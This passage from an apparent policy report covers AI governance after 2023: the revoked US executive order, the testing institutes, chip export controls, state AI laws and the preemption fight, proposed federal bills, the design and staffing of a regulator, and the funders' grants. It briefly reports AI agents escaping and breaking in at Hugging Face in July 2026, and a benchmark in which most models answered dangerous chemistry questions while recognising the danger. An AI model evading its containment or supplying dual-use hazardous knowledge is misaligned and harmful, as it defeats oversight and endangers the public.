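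Their work on licensing may have had some effect. Mitt Romney said a Senate hearing with Alstott as a witness "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". He later proposed a new federal office to oversee advanced AI, but he was about to retire, and Congress didn't act on his proposal either. The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023) lists Murdick of CSET beside Alstott.

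### How much the early bets mattered

The chip controls are the best example in favor of early funding. CSET had been working on chips for more than three years when the Commerce Department published the controls, and several of the people who pushed for them had worked at CSET. The grant plausibly made the controls somewhat earlier and more focused on AI, though China policy was already heading towards restrictions. Even a one-year advance would be a large return on one grant if the controls were wise, and a large harm if they weren't.

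The grants probably affected the content of section 4 of the 2023 order more than the decision to issue it. Even without RAND, ChatGPT, the companies and the president's own wish to act would have led him to issue some order, but it might have had a vaguer threshold based on computing power, or none. In Britain, the funded groups mainly shortened the time between the government's decision and a working team.

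None of these successes came from money that first reached its recipients during the rush. CSET's staff had years of preparation, and RAND's 2023 grants went to an established institution whose leaders had just left the White House. This supports the urgency argument's case for building capacity early, but only weakly supports hurried spending on newcomers once a window has opened.

Several records could change these judgements. Comparing RAND's drafts with the versions White House staff circulated before and after would give the most direct evidence of whether RAND shaped the reporting rule. In September 2024, Cruz gave RAND two weeks to explain its role and name everyone who had worked on the order. Interagency papers on the chip controls would show whether CSET's studies supplied the technical limits or only the general idea. The most useful evidence on the 10²⁶ threshold would be the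 date the number first appeared in a White House draft, since a date before July 2023 would rule out GovAI's published proposal as the source.

The failure to find such documents so far isn't evidence that they don't exist. TASO, a British centre that evaluates higher education programmes, repeats an example from Bennett and a colleague about feeling for change in a pocket. Finding nothing is good evidence that the pocket is empty, because a coin would be hard to miss. A search for official drafts could easily miss them, since most are closed to the public. The public can't request records from Biden's White House until January 2030, five years after he left office, and some may stay closed for longer.

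## What survived the change of US policy in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Britain's testing institute, which began in the same week as the order, survived a change of government and by late 2026 had about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. These differences matter because the urgency argument rests partly on the claim that early rules persist. If a funder helps to produce a rule that disappears after the next election, the benefit lasts only until then.

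### What makes a reform last

Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, asked why some widely praised American reforms lasted after they passed while others did not. According to the summary in Kelman (2008), *How to sustain reforms*, most of the reforms in the book lost much of their force and some nearly vanished. Besides repeal, one cause was what Patashnik calls "smothering", in which a law remains in place while newer policies defeat its purpose.

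Patashnik said in a Niskanen Center podcast interview that a policy tends to last if it creates groups that want to keep it, leads people or companies to make investments that depend on it, and weakens its opponents. He gives little weight to opinion polls from the time a law passes, and more to interest groups, because they follow the details long after most voters stop paying attention.

Airline deregulation lasted partly because Congress also abolished the agency that had protected airlines from competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but did not change Congress's procedures for passing tax bills, and lobbyists later won new loopholes. Patashnik and Zelizer discuss both cases in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, along with the Model Cities programme of the 1960s. Its planners wanted to test intensive aid in a dozen cities, but by the time Congress passed it, 227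 congressional districts were eligible for the same total sum. Each place got so little that nobody fought for the programme, and a few years later the government merged it into another one.

New programmes are most at risk in their first decade. Patashnik cites a study by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, who found that in those years a federal programme has a 4% to 5% chance each year of ending or changing, and about a 1% chance of ending outright. At 4.5% a year, the chance that a programme ends or changes within ten years is

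1 − 0.955¹⁰ = 37%

and the chance of outright termination is about 10%. An executive order has less protection than these programmes, because one person can undo it.

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) examines how long executive orders last. In a post on Notice & Comment, a Yale law blog, Thrower reports that orders issued during conflict between the president and Congress last longer because they tend to be better made and more widely supported. This finding suggests that Biden's AI order, signed while Republicans controlled the House, had better than average prospects. But the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, which made the average a poor guide to how long it would last.

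AI safety rules also have two features that could make them hard to keep in place. Their benefits are spread thinly over the public, while their costs fall on a few rich companies that pay close attention to the details. And many such rules would follow an accident. Patashnik and Zelizer expected opponents of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial law to argue, once markets had recovered, that it was a response to a crisis that had ended. Opponents could say the same of any AI law that Congress passes in response to an accident.

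Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that analysts usually ask whether a proposal can pass and rarely ask whether it will build support afterwards. The usual test of a shelf-ready proposal also leaves out later support, because it asks only whether officials could adopt the proposal at once.

### The products of 2023 compared

The table compares the products of the 2023 window, along with the chip controls that began in 2022, by the features that affect durability.

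| Product | Legal form | Money | Who would defend it | What reversal takes | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | President's order | None of its own | Few organised groups with much to lose | A signature | Revoked January 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Office within NIST, with no law of its own | About $10 million a year | Some AI companies and members of Congress | Neglect is enough | Under its third name; no permanent director |
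| Chip controls | Commerce Department rules under an export law | The department's enforcement budget | Critics of China in both parties | A new rule, or generous licensing | In force, but looser for some chips |
| Fellows and staff | Jobs and loans of staff | Donors and agency budgets | The offices they work for | Ending a post | Many still in policy; share in government unknown |
| Company commitments | Voluntary promises | None | The companies, while it suits them | Nothing formal | A new voluntary accord, with no announced monitoring |
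| UK institute | Part of a government department | About $80 million a year | Ministers of both main parties | A minister's decision | Operating under a new name |
| EU AI Act | Law binding on 27 countries | EU and national regulators | Regulators, consumer and rights groups | A new EU law | In force, with major duties postponed |

Legal form explains only some of these results. The order was binding but easy to revoke, and it was the first to end. The British and American institutes have fared very differently, even though neither had its own law.

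The EU AI Act has the strongest legal form on the list, but parts of it have still been delayed. It came into force in August 2024, and most of its rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply two years later. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies had been paying to prepare for the rules before anyone had seen their benefits. Patashnik describes a similar problem with the Affordable Care Act, the US health law of 2010. Its costs were visible at once, but some of its main benefits took three or four years to arrive. The AI Act is still law, and repealing it would require the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member governments.

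It is harder to tell what happened to the people the funders supported. Federal agencies lost many staff in 2025, and Horizon's retention figure counts think tank jobs as well as government posts. People who lose their jobs still keep their knowledge and contacts, so these may be the most lasting result of the funding, though nobody has measured this well.

### The American testing centre

Biden's Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute without legislation. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order exempted statutory documents, so a name set by law would have been harder to change.

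AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November 2026 that the US centre received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET averaged more than $10 million a year. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The centre stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff now report informally to a White House office.

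Some people think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Others fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry. Patashnik and Zelizer describe an earlier case that supports this fear. Around 1970 the federal housing department tried to reduce residential segregation, with support from the courts and advocacy groups, but it lacked the independence to withstand a backlash. The commission that fought racial discrimination in employment was more successful.

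The centre is still doing technical work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, it developed October's guidance on AI agents with two security agencies, drawing on its own experience of testing advanced models. It also helped the company Scale AI build a test, which Scale published under a partnership announced in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time and usually answered questions even when they recognised that the questions could be dangerous.

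Some of the technical ability that the 2023 window created still exists, but the public sees little of the resulting findings about particular companies' models. White House testing plans have been just as private. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that officials had finished a voluntary testing framework without disclosing its measures or when companies would start using it. Officials still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. This looks like Patashnik's smothering, although officials might reply that secrecy is normal for security work.

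In Britain, Labour won power in July 2024 and kept the AI Safety Institute, which a Conservative government had founded, renaming it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute had started with a large budget, so it could hire experts before the election. It also wasn't seen as one party's project, as the Biden order had come to be. It isn't possible to tell from two institutes which of these differences mattered more, and philanthropists had little influence on how much the Treasury contributed.

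### Chip controls under a new president

The chip export controls survived because many members of Congress in both parties wanted them, although the Commerce Department can loosen them without a vote. In May 2025 the department dropped a wider rule from Biden's last days, which would have limited chip sales to most of the world, but kept the main limits on China. That December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

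Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both now on a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted its H200 shipments to China. Commerce agents had also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, for suspected smuggling. According to The New York Times, the case moved to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

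The scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent then pushed policy back towards tighter controls. In November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and it put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Members of Congress want to attach chip limits to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. If that passes, a policy that began as a Commerce rule in 2022 will have the protection of a statute after four years and a change of president. Officials who act quickly can hope their rules will later become statutes, but here that depended on a scandal nobody could have planned for.

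### The fight over preemption

States kept passing AI laws after the Biden order was revoked, and the industry's main goal became a federal rule to override them. In 2025 its allies in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than that margin suggests. Senators had been negotiating a shorter version until shortly before the vote, and when that deal collapsed, even supporters of a moratorium voted to remove it.

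After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

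Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. His group had no final court ruling on the question by late November. Trump's order is also as easy to revoke as Biden's was, which is now a disadvantage for people who want preemption.

White House pressure still affected state legislation. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) follows Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, whose bill would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died. Fiefia won 69.5% of the vote in a June primary against a sitting state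 senator, and plans to reintroduce the bill.

Colorado's case is less clear. In May 2026 the state replaced its AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. But legislators had postponed the original Act in 2025, before Trump's order, so the federal suit may only have added to doubts they already had.

### The main state laws

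| State law | Main dates | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Signed May 2024; replaced 14 May 2026; replacement takes effect 1 January 2027 | First set duties for AI that makes important decisions about people; the replacement relies mainly on notices |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Signed June 2025; in force since January 2026 | Bans some deliberately harmful uses |
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers |
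| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar duties for frontier developers |
| Illinois frontier safety law | Passed the legislature by early June 2026 | Similar duties for frontier developers |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Signed after the industry asked for a veto on 7 May 2026 | Broad AI law |

Three of these laws apply mainly to the companies that safety funders worry about most. California's came a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, and legislator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. A missed window therefore reopened quite soon in California, for a narrower bill whose author had learned what the governor would accept. Wiener takes his seat in the US House in January.

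The industry's case against this variety is partly about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group's own economist assumed preemption would bring. The better argument is that companies face conflicting duties. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at a December panel that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while others restrict the personal data they need to do it (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

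### Three versions of one federal bill

In Congress, preemption became part of a bargain in which states would give up some powers in return for federal safety rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have offered three versions of it.

| Version | What states would lose |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June 2026 | For three years, any law specifically regulating the development of AI models |
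| FRONTIER Act, 23 July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Trahan's outline, 19 November 2026 | Only rules weaker than the federal ones |

The June draft met immediate opposition. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling it a "generational mistake". His group, which Open Philanthropy had funded, was already running advertisements in Trahan's state. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

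An expiry date might not have helped the states much, because AI companies have the money and lobbyists to ask for another three years. Patashnik advises legislators who must make some programmes temporary to choose the ones whose beneficiaries will fight to renew them. By that reasoning, an expiry date is a poor idea for a safety rule, because few organised groups would be ready to defend it. This counts against a former Center for AI Policy employee's suggestion that safety advocates should write expiry dates into their own laws.

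Advocates may have influenced the first change to the bill, since it followed their campaign and narrowed the clause they had attacked. The election seems to explain the second change better. Trahan released the outline 16 days after Democrats won both chambers, when she no longer needed a Republican to get a bill through the House. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the new version, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that she may go ahead without him. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

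Lawyers call the November approach "floor preemption" because states may go above the federal standard but not below it. A court might have trouble deciding whether a state's law is stricter than the federal one if, for example, the state required more information in each incident report but gave companies longer to file it. Trahan has not yet released the full text, so it isn't known how such cases would be decided.

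### A second window

The agent incidents of July 2026, the accord of September and the Democratic victory of November each created a different policy opening. The break-in at Hugging Face gave members of Congress a reason to act. In a statement published by Rep. Trahan's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described that week's escape as exactly the kind of incident that companies shouldn't hide. Yet Congress passed none of that summer's AI safety bills.

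The accord gave the executive branch a way to respond without a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September, and it calls for internal and outside auditors. It has the same weakness as the promises companies made to Biden in 2023, since no law enforces it and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor compliance. The companies would also choose the auditors. AP notes that the accord leaves open the possibility of later regulation.

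The third window opened with the election, on a date everyone knew in advance. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They will control committees, hearings and subpoenas, which the president cannot veto. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. A company could refuse that request more easily than a subpoena.

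Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals that range from voluntary reporting of AI flaws to a ban on AI that exceeds human abilities (superintelligence). Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until a new safety agency exists. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would let people sue over cyberattacks by AI agents. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, wants NIST to write enforceable standards and independent auditors to check models before release.

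Several of the most important items are still outlines. Cantwell has published six principles, and Wiener has an agenda. The prepared bills differ on who should be in charge. Some Democrats favour NIST, and others favour a charter like the one a national bank needs. Funded groups helped to write and defend some of this material, but they can't settle the choice between agencies, which committee leaders will fight over.

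### The filibuster and the veto

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans. A bill that Trump vetoed would need two-thirds of each chamber to become law. With every member voting, that is 67 senators and 290 representatives, so 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House would have to join the Democrats. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November.

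Large bipartisan majorities exist on nearby issues. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. That is more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but many senators like faster permits for reasons unrelated to AI, and a vote to continue work on a bill is easier than a vote against the president. Another route is to attach AI rules to a bill the president needs, such as the defence budget.

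According to a National Law Review analysis, proposals on children's online safety and chip controls will probably have the best chances, while many others may have to wait until after the 2028 election unless there is a major AI incident. A bad showing in the midterms could also lead some Republicans to reconsider, and two-thirds of voters in an October survey wanted more regulation.

The obstacles to passing an AI law may make one that does pass more durable. Patashnik cites research by Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead, who found that Congress is more likely to repeal a law that only one party supported. Any AI law before January 2029 will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes, so it should be safer from repeal than one that Democrats pass alone later. However, Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that laws passed under divided government are more likely to be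 amended, so a law from the next Congress might well survive but be amended substantially.

### Was quick executive action a mistake?

The case against the 2023 order is that Biden could have pressed Congress for a narrow law on reporting and testing instead, while ChatGPT was new and the companies were cooperative. The order gave Republicans something to campaign against, and its use of an emergency law made that easier.

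Suppose that the order and a law would have done the same good in each year they were in force, and that the law would have lasted ten years. The order lasted 1.25 years, so it was a mistake if it reduced the chance of the law by more than

1.25 / 10 = 12.5 percentage points

Officials in 2023 didn't know who would win the next election, though. The order would have lasted at least 5.25 years if Democrats had kept the White House, so at even odds its expected life was at least 3.25 years. On that basis, officials should have refused to sign only if they thought the order would cut the chance of a law by about a third.

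Quick executive action was probably the only action available in Washington in 2023. Republicans controlled the House, which had no speaker for most of October, and the licensing plan had stalled despite support from OpenAI's chief executive. Congress passed no broad AI law in the following three years, even after an accident left it with several prepared bills.

The Commerce Department proposed the reporting rule in September 2024, more than ten months after Biden's executive order on AI, and hadn't finished it when Trump took office. A new administration can drop a proposed rule almost immediately, but to repeal a final rule it normally has to publish its reasons, take public comments and defend the decision in court. With more staff who knew how to write such a rule, the department might have finished it in time.

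State legislatures were also open to work on AI governance. Colorado's law is now narrower, but California's is in force and has survived every preemption attempt so far. A funder who looked only at who was in the White House in 2023 would have missed the places where rules lasted.

The testing centre could still gain a firmer basis. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office shows that the June draft opened with provisions that would have written the centre into law. OpenAI has asked for the centre to have more money and support, so at least one powerful company might defend it. A statute wouldn't guarantee a budget or an independent director, but the next president couldn't change the centre's purpose with a memo alone.

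## Research on how an AI regulator would work, and whether urgency displaced it

A law that made the American testing centre permanent would leave most of the design work undone, including deciding whom the centre hires, what it may demand from a company, and what happens when a company refuses. Winter and Bullock think building this capacity takes years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. Research on how a regulator should work also takes time, and few people read it before a regulator exists, so a funder in a hurry has reasons to leave it for later.

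### What a regulator's designers have to settle

| Question | Main choices | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Which agency? | A new one, an existing one, or several that share the job | A new agency can take years to create, and existing ones may not want the job |
| What powers and information? | Voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, inspections, power to stop a release | Confidential reports on AI models are worth stealing |
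| Licence or audit? | Permission in advance, or checks on a company's own safety plan | Licences can delay useful products; audits can become a formality |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers, fees on companies, or companies that hire their own auditors | An auditor may go easy on a paying client |
| Pay and hiring | Ordinary government pay, a special pay scale, or outside experts on call | AI companies can pay many times more |
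| Court review | Binding rules after public comment, or quicker guidance | Guidance doesn't bind anyone |
| Capture by industry | Limits on moving between regulator and company, rotation of staff, outside advice | The same limits put off recruits |
| Revising thresholds | Congress sets them, or the agency does | Laws go out of date; agencies answer less directly to voters |

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) turns some of these questions into a scoring scale. A policy earns little credit for vague statements about impartiality. The top score requires independence guaranteed by law, the power to make rules and investigate, and protected long-term funding with plans to recruit, train and keep staff. The scale helps compare laws on paper, but a country could score well without its government working out how many people the regulator needs.

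An American agency that writes a binding rule normally faces the same public comments and court review as one that repeals it. A court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored relevant data or failed to explain itself. As *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out, an AI agency would face this test whenever it revised its licensing criteria, which it would have to do often. Rules about an agency's own staff, organisation and procedure don't need public comment. If an agency could treat its criteria as procedure, it could revise them much faster, but the public would lose its chance to object. A legal scholar could spend a year studying whether courts would allow this before anyone drafts a bill.

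### Staffing an auditor

Audits are one example of what this research would involve. Suppose Congress requires outside audits of the five or so companies that build the most advanced models. Winter and Bullock want auditors to check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the proposal from GovAI staff and others, adds that auditors need experience with the newest models, deep access to them, and enough time and money, because a shallow audit gives false assurance.

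The following numbers are invented, but they are not extravagant. Six auditors spend three months a year on each company's safety plan, or 18 person-months. Four auditors spend a month testing each major new model, and each company releases four such models a year, which adds 16 person-months. The total is

5 × (18 + 16) = 170 person-months

After leave, training and work on new tests, an auditor has perhaps eight months a year for audits, so the job needs 22 auditors. Another eight people, made up of lawyers, security staff and managers, bring the total to 30. At $350,000 each for pay, benefits, offices and some computing, they would cost $10.5 million a year, slightly more than the US testing centre's budget. If the companies paid instead, each would pay $2.1 million, a small sum for a business that spends $100 million or more to train a model.

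The auditor's budget depends mostly on what counts as a new model. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) notes that companies change their models' weights almost weekly. If each update needed its own test, the auditor would have to be more than six times as large.

| What the auditors check | Person-months a year | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|
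| Each company's safety plan | 90 | 12 |
| The plan and four major models per company | 170 | 22 |
| The plan and every weekly update | 1,130 | 142 |

The European Union has already run into this problem. Winter and Bullock report that under its AI Act it is often unclear whether a modified model is a new model with its own duties or a new version of the old one. Ball would avoid this by regulating the company instead of the model, which corresponds roughly to the first row. However, that could mean nobody outside the company tests a model before its public release. *Frontier AI Regulation* calls for a process in which outsiders can quickly assess a proposed change before the company makes it, but does not estimate how many outsiders that would take.

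Averages also don't show busy periods. AI companies often release models within weeks of one another. If all five released one in the same month, the tests would occupy 20 of the 22 auditors, and work on the safety plans would stop.

Hiring staff would probably be harder than paying them. Many of the people who can do this work are employed by the five companies, where they can earn orders of magnitude more than a government salary, according to Winter and Bullock. A rule against auditing a former employer would do little harm. If the 22 came in equal numbers from the five companies, about 18 would be free to audit each one. A rule against joining any of the five companies for two years after leaving the auditor would be a much greater burden on recruits, because it would close off the best-paid jobs in their field. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists such cooling-off periods among the defences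 against capture, along with rotating staff between roles. A designer would want to know how many good candidates each defence would drive away, which could be studied because financial and drug regulators have enough experience with similar rules.

State laws have settled little of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require companies to publish their safety plans. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but lets them choose the assessors. The lawyers Winter and Bullock see audits as the next step. They support the idea behind several state bills that would set up "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI developers. Somebody would then have to decide which of those bodies were competent, and Winter and Bullock think most state governments lack the capacity even to handle companies' confidential reports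 securely.

### Who should do the checking

Proposals for an AI regulator predate funders' interest in one. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, proposed a federal agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, because programs that learn from data fail in ways their makers can neither predict nor explain. His example was Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Its engineers had several explanations and couldn't tell which was right. Tutt's agency would sort programs by complexity and set standards for their design and performance. It could require companies to disclose how their programs work, and it would have to approve the most dangerous ones before anyone could sell them.

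Critics objected to both the new agency and approval in advance. O'Brien (2022), in *Do We Need a New Digital Regulatory Agency in the U.S.?*, wanted more technical knowledge inside existing agencies. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* treats licensing as part of an "onslaught" of proposed rules that also includes compulsory audits and wider liability. Governments have mostly relied on existing agencies, as O'Brien preferred. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 144 bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI. Only nine were dedicated AI regulators, and four in five of the 144 existed before they were given AI duties.

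Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, doubted that any public agency could keep up with industry. In 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. In their scheme, a government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and licenses several private regulators. Companies must buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators compete for customers by finding cheaper or better methods, and a regulator that misses the required result can lose its licence. Unlike in self-regulation, politicians, who answer to voters, choose the goal.

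Regulators might compete by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield considered this danger and examined two failures of shared public and private oversight, the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They drew more encouraging lessons from the private certification of medical devices and from Britain's regulators of legal services.

Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version, repeats that regulators should not compete on quality, because each must reach the government's target to keep its licence. That protection works only if the government can measure whether regulators reach the target. Road deaths are easy to count, but a low chance of losing control of an AI system is hard to measure, and a private regulator could miss such a target for years without anyone noticing.

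*Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of two populations, private regulators and AI companies, to examine the incentives. It warns against rewarding regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies will learn how hard the regulators look and adjust. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found. A lawmaker could use this finding directly, though it comes from a model rather than a working market. The model also does not specify who the private regulators would be. They might be start-ups founded by former AI company staff, or existing institutions that add a new line of business.

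*Frontier AI Regulation* proposed a system of public regulation that would begin with safety standards and ways for regulators to see what companies are doing. A supervisory body would then investigate, publish violations and impose fines. If the risks became severe enough, companies would need a licence to release a model widely, and possibly to develop one, since models can be stolen before release and companies often use them internally first. The paper also warned about "potential downsides to rushing regulation", including rules that harden too early. In a footnote, it calls the choice of agency very important but offers no opinion on it. Three years later, two bills introduced on the same day in July 2026 would give emergency powers over AI to different departments.

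In October 2023 Toner and colleagues at CSET published a report on managing the risks of future models, and Toner and Tim Fist wrote an article on design choices for regulation. Harvard's Kennedy School published a paper on the pitfalls of approval regulation. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) proposed starting with broad principles and moving to detailed rules as regulators learn.

Under Ball's voluntary scheme, a developer could join a private body, authorised by the government, that certifies its safety practices. In return, people harmed when a customer misuses the developer's model could not sue the developer. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Winter and Bullock like much of this but point out that Ball's scheme and Hadfield and Clark's both need a capable government office to license the private bodies and dismiss bad ones. Private regulation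 would reduce the number of public experts a country needs but would not solve the problem of hiring them.

| Proposal | Who would check the companies | Who stood behind the work |
|---|---|---|
| Tutt, 2017 | A new federal agency | A Justice Department lawyer writing in his own name, who thanked colleagues but no funder |
| Clark and Hadfield, 2020 | Private regulators under government licence | OpenAI and the University of Toronto |
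| *Frontier AI Regulation*, 2023 | A supervisory authority, with licences if risks grow | GovAI, which Open Philanthropy funded, with staff of AI companies, universities and think tanks |
| Ball, 2025 | Private certifiers that companies may join | Fathom, the Mercatus Center and the Foundation for American Innovation |
| Winter and Bullock, 2026 | Government testing offices and outside auditors | Winter directs the Institute for Law & AI |

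Companies contributed to some of the best-known work. Clark worked for OpenAI when he wrote the 2020 paper and for Anthropic, which he co-founded, by the time of the later version. OpenAI also published the 2023 proposal on its website as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023). People who build advanced models know things that a regulator's designers need to know, but they also have an interest in which agency does the regulating and how much an audit costs. Independent funding for this research would therefore be valuable even if the companies' contributions were entirely sincere.

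### What the funders paid for

Open Philanthropy was the main funder, and its 2020 list allows a rough count of what it funded before ChatGPT. The table shows the 22 grants that were more than 90% about governance, sorted by recipient and apparent purpose.

| Kind of work | Grants | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Security and foreign policy | 8 | CNAS (four), CSET, CSIS, a Stanford security centre, the consultancy RHGM |
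| Training | 4 | The Wilson Center (three), scholarships |
| Gaining assurance that AI systems are reliable | 3 | The researcher Andrew Lohn, RAND for Lohn, the consultancy WestExec |
| General research on AI governance | 3 | GovAI, and its founder Allan Dafoe at Oxford and Yale |
| Trends and forecasts | 2 | MIT, George Mason University |
| Law | 1 | UCLA, for Edward Parson and Richard Re |
| International forum | 1 | World Economic Forum |

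None of the 22 entries mentions the design of a regulator. The grant to the two UCLA law professors comes closest, and it makes up 5% of the total. A regulator has to know how to test an AI system, so the three assurance grants could also count, which would bring the share to 18%. Adding the three grants for general governance research would bring it to 32%. That would be generous, but it has some basis because GovAI staff later led the 2023 proposal. The other 15 grants went to organisations with broader aims, such as the career charity 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute, and none of those is an obvious place for research on a regulator's design.

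The larger, later grants to CSET and RAND are harder to classify because they let the recipients choose the work. Both organisations produced some work on how to regulate AI, but readers can't tell how much from the grant records, and anyone who looked for a grant called "regulator design" would wrongly conclude there was none.

In its later request for proposals, Open Philanthropy named six subject areas. A study of how to run an AI regulator would fit under "policy development" or "law". Open Philanthropy also invited researchers to take an existing proposal and work out a different way to implement it, or show that it can't work, and suggested case studies of earlier dangerous technologies. Of the seven example research projects, *Frontier AI Regulation* is the only one mainly about how to regulate, and a paper on liability law is the next closest. The request also lists eight training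 programmes as examples. These lists show what the funder expected applicants to have in mind, though not how much it planned to spend on each kind of work.

Research on regulator design grew from almost nothing to a modest amount. Even the main funder's list of model projects, drawn up after the 2023 rush, included some of this work. Clark and Hadfield wrote in 2020 that most research on designing regulatory systems took place in the public sector, which also suggests that philanthropists had taken little interest by then.

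### Whether urgency crowded it out

Research on how an AI regulator would work did not shrink or stall as money moved to placement and advocacy, as it would have if urgency had displaced it. The count for 2015 to 2020 shows that there was very little of it to displace. Before ChatGPT, the main proposals were Tutt's and Clark and Hadfield's. Most of the work described here came afterwards, when attention to AI was highest. Publications on every AI subject also multiplied in those years, so we can infer little from this growth about the field's share of attention.

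Short timelines also can't have caused the shortage of research on regulators, because the shortage already existed when Open Philanthropy's timelines were long. In 2020 the funder was writing about AI capabilities that would come into use over decades, and it still paid for almost no research on regulators.

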